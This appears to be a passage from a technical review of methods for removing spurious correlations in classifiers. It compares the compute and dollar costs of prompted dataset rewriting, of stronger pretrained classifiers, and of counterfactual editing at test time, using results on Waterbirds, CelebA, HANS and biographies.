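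Unlike SAGE, the search needs group labels for the validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for standard training and 10.4 points for discarding examples. However, labelling may take fewer resources than a generator. At five seconds per image, one person could label the backgrounds of all 1,199 Waterbirds validation images in under two hours, and the gender of all 19,867 CelebA validation portraits in about 28 hours. Someone must know the spurious feature to label it, so SAGE is a better use of compute when nobody does.

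### The price of prompted rewriting

Prompting an existing language model needs no fine-tuning, and providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. The cost of rewriting a dataset is

$$\text{cost} = N \cdot V \cdot \frac{t_{in}\,p_{in} + t_{out}\,p_{out}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

where $N$ is the number of texts and $V$ the number of alternative values of the spurious feature. Each rewrite uses $t_{in}$ tokens of input and $t_{out}$ tokens of output, at prices $p_{in}$ and $p_{out}$ per million.

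Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comments of 200 tokens each, the spurious feature has one alternative value, and the instructions take 400 tokens. Each rewrite then has 600 tokens of input and 200 of output, or 60 million and 20 million in total. The table uses the prices on Anthropic's *Pricing* page in November 2026, with a 50% discount for requests that can wait:

| Model | Price per million tokens, input and output | 100,000 rewrites | With the discount |
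|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | \$0.10 and \$0.50 | \$16 | \$8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | \$2 and \$10 | \$320 | \$160 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | \$4 and \$20 | \$640 | \$320 |

The human rewrites that Kaushik and colleagues collected cost about 72 cents each, while a rewrite by Haiku 5.5 costs less than a fiftieth of a cent. OpenAI's enterprise price for GPT-6 Luna is the same as the price of Haiku 5.5, and its price for GPT-6 Sol is the same as that of Sonnet 5.5.

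Generation can cost several times more if the model reasons before it answers. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning per rewrite, Haiku 5.5 would cost \$66 instead of \$16. Checking the rewrites also adds to the cost. Having Sonnet 5.5 compare each Opus 5.5 rewrite with the original, at 800 input tokens and 20 output tokens per check, raises the total from \$640 to \$820.

These amounts are small compared with the cost of having people check the rewrites, which is the main cost of prompted rewriting for short texts. At a minute each, one person needs about 17 hours to check 1,000 rewrites, a 1% sample.

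### Several spurious features at once

The number of possible versions of a text doubles with each spurious feature that can be present or absent, so $m$ features give $2^m$ versions, including the original. With the eight identities in CivilComments, each comment has 256 versions, 255 of them rewrites. Generating every rewrite for 100,000 comments would cost about \$4,100 with Haiku 5.5 and \$163,000 with Opus 5.5. Many of the rewrites would be absurd, since few real comments mention all eight identities.

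Changing one identity at a time needs only eight rewrites per comment, but it does little to break the correlations. Each identity keeps its original value in eight of the nine versions (the original and its eight rewrites), so if toxic comments mention an identity more often than other comments do, 7/9 of that gap remains.

Random combinations work better. If each rewrite includes each identity independently with probability one half, one rewrite per comment leaves half of the gap and four leave a fifth. Four random rewrites take half as much compute as eight single changes and remove far more of the correlation, although larger edits are more likely to change the label by accident.

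GPU hours grow in the same way for methods that fine-tune a generator for each group. Clustered DreamBooth needs 12 generators for Waterbirds and would need 24 if the dataset had a second binary spurious feature.

### A stronger classifier instead

The same compute could also go into a larger or better pretrained classifier. Wu and colleagues tested their generated data with four classifiers. The last column is the average gain over SNLI-hard, two hard versions of MultiNLI, HANS and the suite of challenge sets:

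| Classifier | HANS, original data | HANS, original plus generated data | Average gain over five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 54.4% | 62.6% | 3.8 points |
| RoBERTa-base | 71.2% | 76.2% | 2.3 points |
| RoBERTa-large | 75.7% | 78.7% | 1.2 points |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 76.3% | 79.1% | 1.1 points |

The gain shrank as the classifiers improved. RoBERTa-large trained on the original data scored 75.7% on HANS, higher than the 67.7% BERT-base scored when trained on the best version of the generated data.

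RoBERTa-base is about as large as BERT-base but learned from much more text before fine-tuning. Switching to it raised the average over the five tests by 6.9 points, nearly twice the gain from generated data, so size is not the main reason for the improvement. RoBERTa-base also takes about as much compute to run as BERT-base. Replacing an old classifier is therefore a better first step than building a generator. Generated data still helped the strongest classifiers somewhat, so the two can be combined.

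Moving up to RoBERTa-large multiplies the compute needed for each prediction by about 3.5. Even so, generation saves compute overall only after a very large number of predictions. If an A100 runs at a third of its top speed, 59 GPU hours equal the extra compute for roughly a billion predictions on short sentence pairs.

A larger network can also increase worst-group error, depending on how it is trained. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) compares networks of different sizes, up to ones large enough to fit every training example. Larger networks had a higher worst-group error when trained with reweighting, because they could memorise the rare examples, but a lower one when majority examples were discarded until the groups were equal. On CelebA, a large network trained this way had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for a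 small network trained with reweighting. Extra compute for a larger classifier is therefore safer on balanced data than on reweighted data. Generated examples can also balance the groups, but they introduce their own errors, so this result may not apply to them.

### Editing each input at test time

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, leave the training data alone and edit the inputs that the classifier has to label. Suppose a classifier sorts biographies into attorneys and paralegals and has learned to associate women with "paralegal". An editor produces a version of the biography for each gender, the classifier labels both, and the final prediction is a weighted average:

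$$f(x) = \sum_{s} w_s(x)\, M(\tau(x,s))$$

Here $\tau(x,s)$ is the text $x$ edited so that its spurious feature has the value $s$, $M$ is the classifier's predicted probability, and the weights $w_s$ add up to one.

The simplest choice is to weight the female and male versions equally. Suppose 95% of paralegals and 5% of attorneys in balanced training data are women. Being a woman then multiplies the odds of "paralegal" by 19, and being a man divides them by 19. If the rest of a biography gives an 80% chance of "paralegal", the classifier predicts 98.7% for the female version and 17.4% for the male one. The average, 58%, doesn't depend on the person's gender, but it is too close to 50%.

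Matton and colleagues prove that fixed weights always rank texts in the best possible order if the edits are perfect and the classifier has learned the training distribution exactly. For the probabilities to be right as well, each version's weight should be the chance of that gender among training biographies with the same content. In the example, the weights are 77% for the female version and 23% for the male one, which gives 80%. The method estimates these weights from the probability the language model assigns to each version. Three checks on unlabelled test data determine whether the method uses these estimates or equal weights.

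They tested the method on biographies and on grading solutions to maths problems, where the spurious feature was a sentence with the user's opinion of the solution. They fine-tuned six language models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on data with a 95% correlation, then reversed the correlation in the test data. Some models learned to predict the whole text and others only the answer. The table gives average accuracy on the reversed test data:

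| Task and fine-tuning | Unedited input | Average over edited versions | Fine-tuning on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, whole text | 5.9% | 59.7% | 57.1% |
| Maths, answer only | 6.4% | 52.1% | 71.5% |
| Biographies, whole text | 29.2% | 84.8% | 85.5% |
| Biographies, answer only | 38.6% | 86.8% | 86.3% |

Editing at test time did as well as balanced training data on biographies. On maths, models trained only on answers did little better than guessing, while balanced data brought them to 71.5%. Averaging can remove the influence of the user's opinion, but it can't teach a model to grade solutions if the model relied on that opinion during training.

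The method also lowers performance when the shortcut still holds. On test data with the original correlation, the ROC-AUC of the models trained on the whole text fell from 96.1% to 72.5% on maths and from 98.8% to 92.1% on biographies.

Matton and colleagues describe the method as much cheaper than training on balanced data but give no compute figures. The saving depends on how many predictions the classifier makes. For each biography, Claude Opus writes the edit and Claude Sonnet checks it. If the edit fails, Opus corrects it and Sonnet checks again. Every prediction therefore takes two to four calls to large models, plus two runs of the classifier. Editing the training set takes the same calls, but only once per training example. With 2,000 training biographies, as in these experiments, editing at test time uses more calls after 2,000 predictions, though it avoids fine-tuning again. A user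 who can send every biography to Opus could instead ask it for the occupation directly, which Matton and colleagues did not test.

Test-time editing makes more sense when a simple rule can edit the text, as it can for the opinions in the maths task. Averaging over the three possible opinions takes three classifier runs and no calls to an editor. Deleting the opinion takes one run and worked about as well for models without fine-tuning, with a ROC-AUC of 61.9% compared with 60.9% for averaging.
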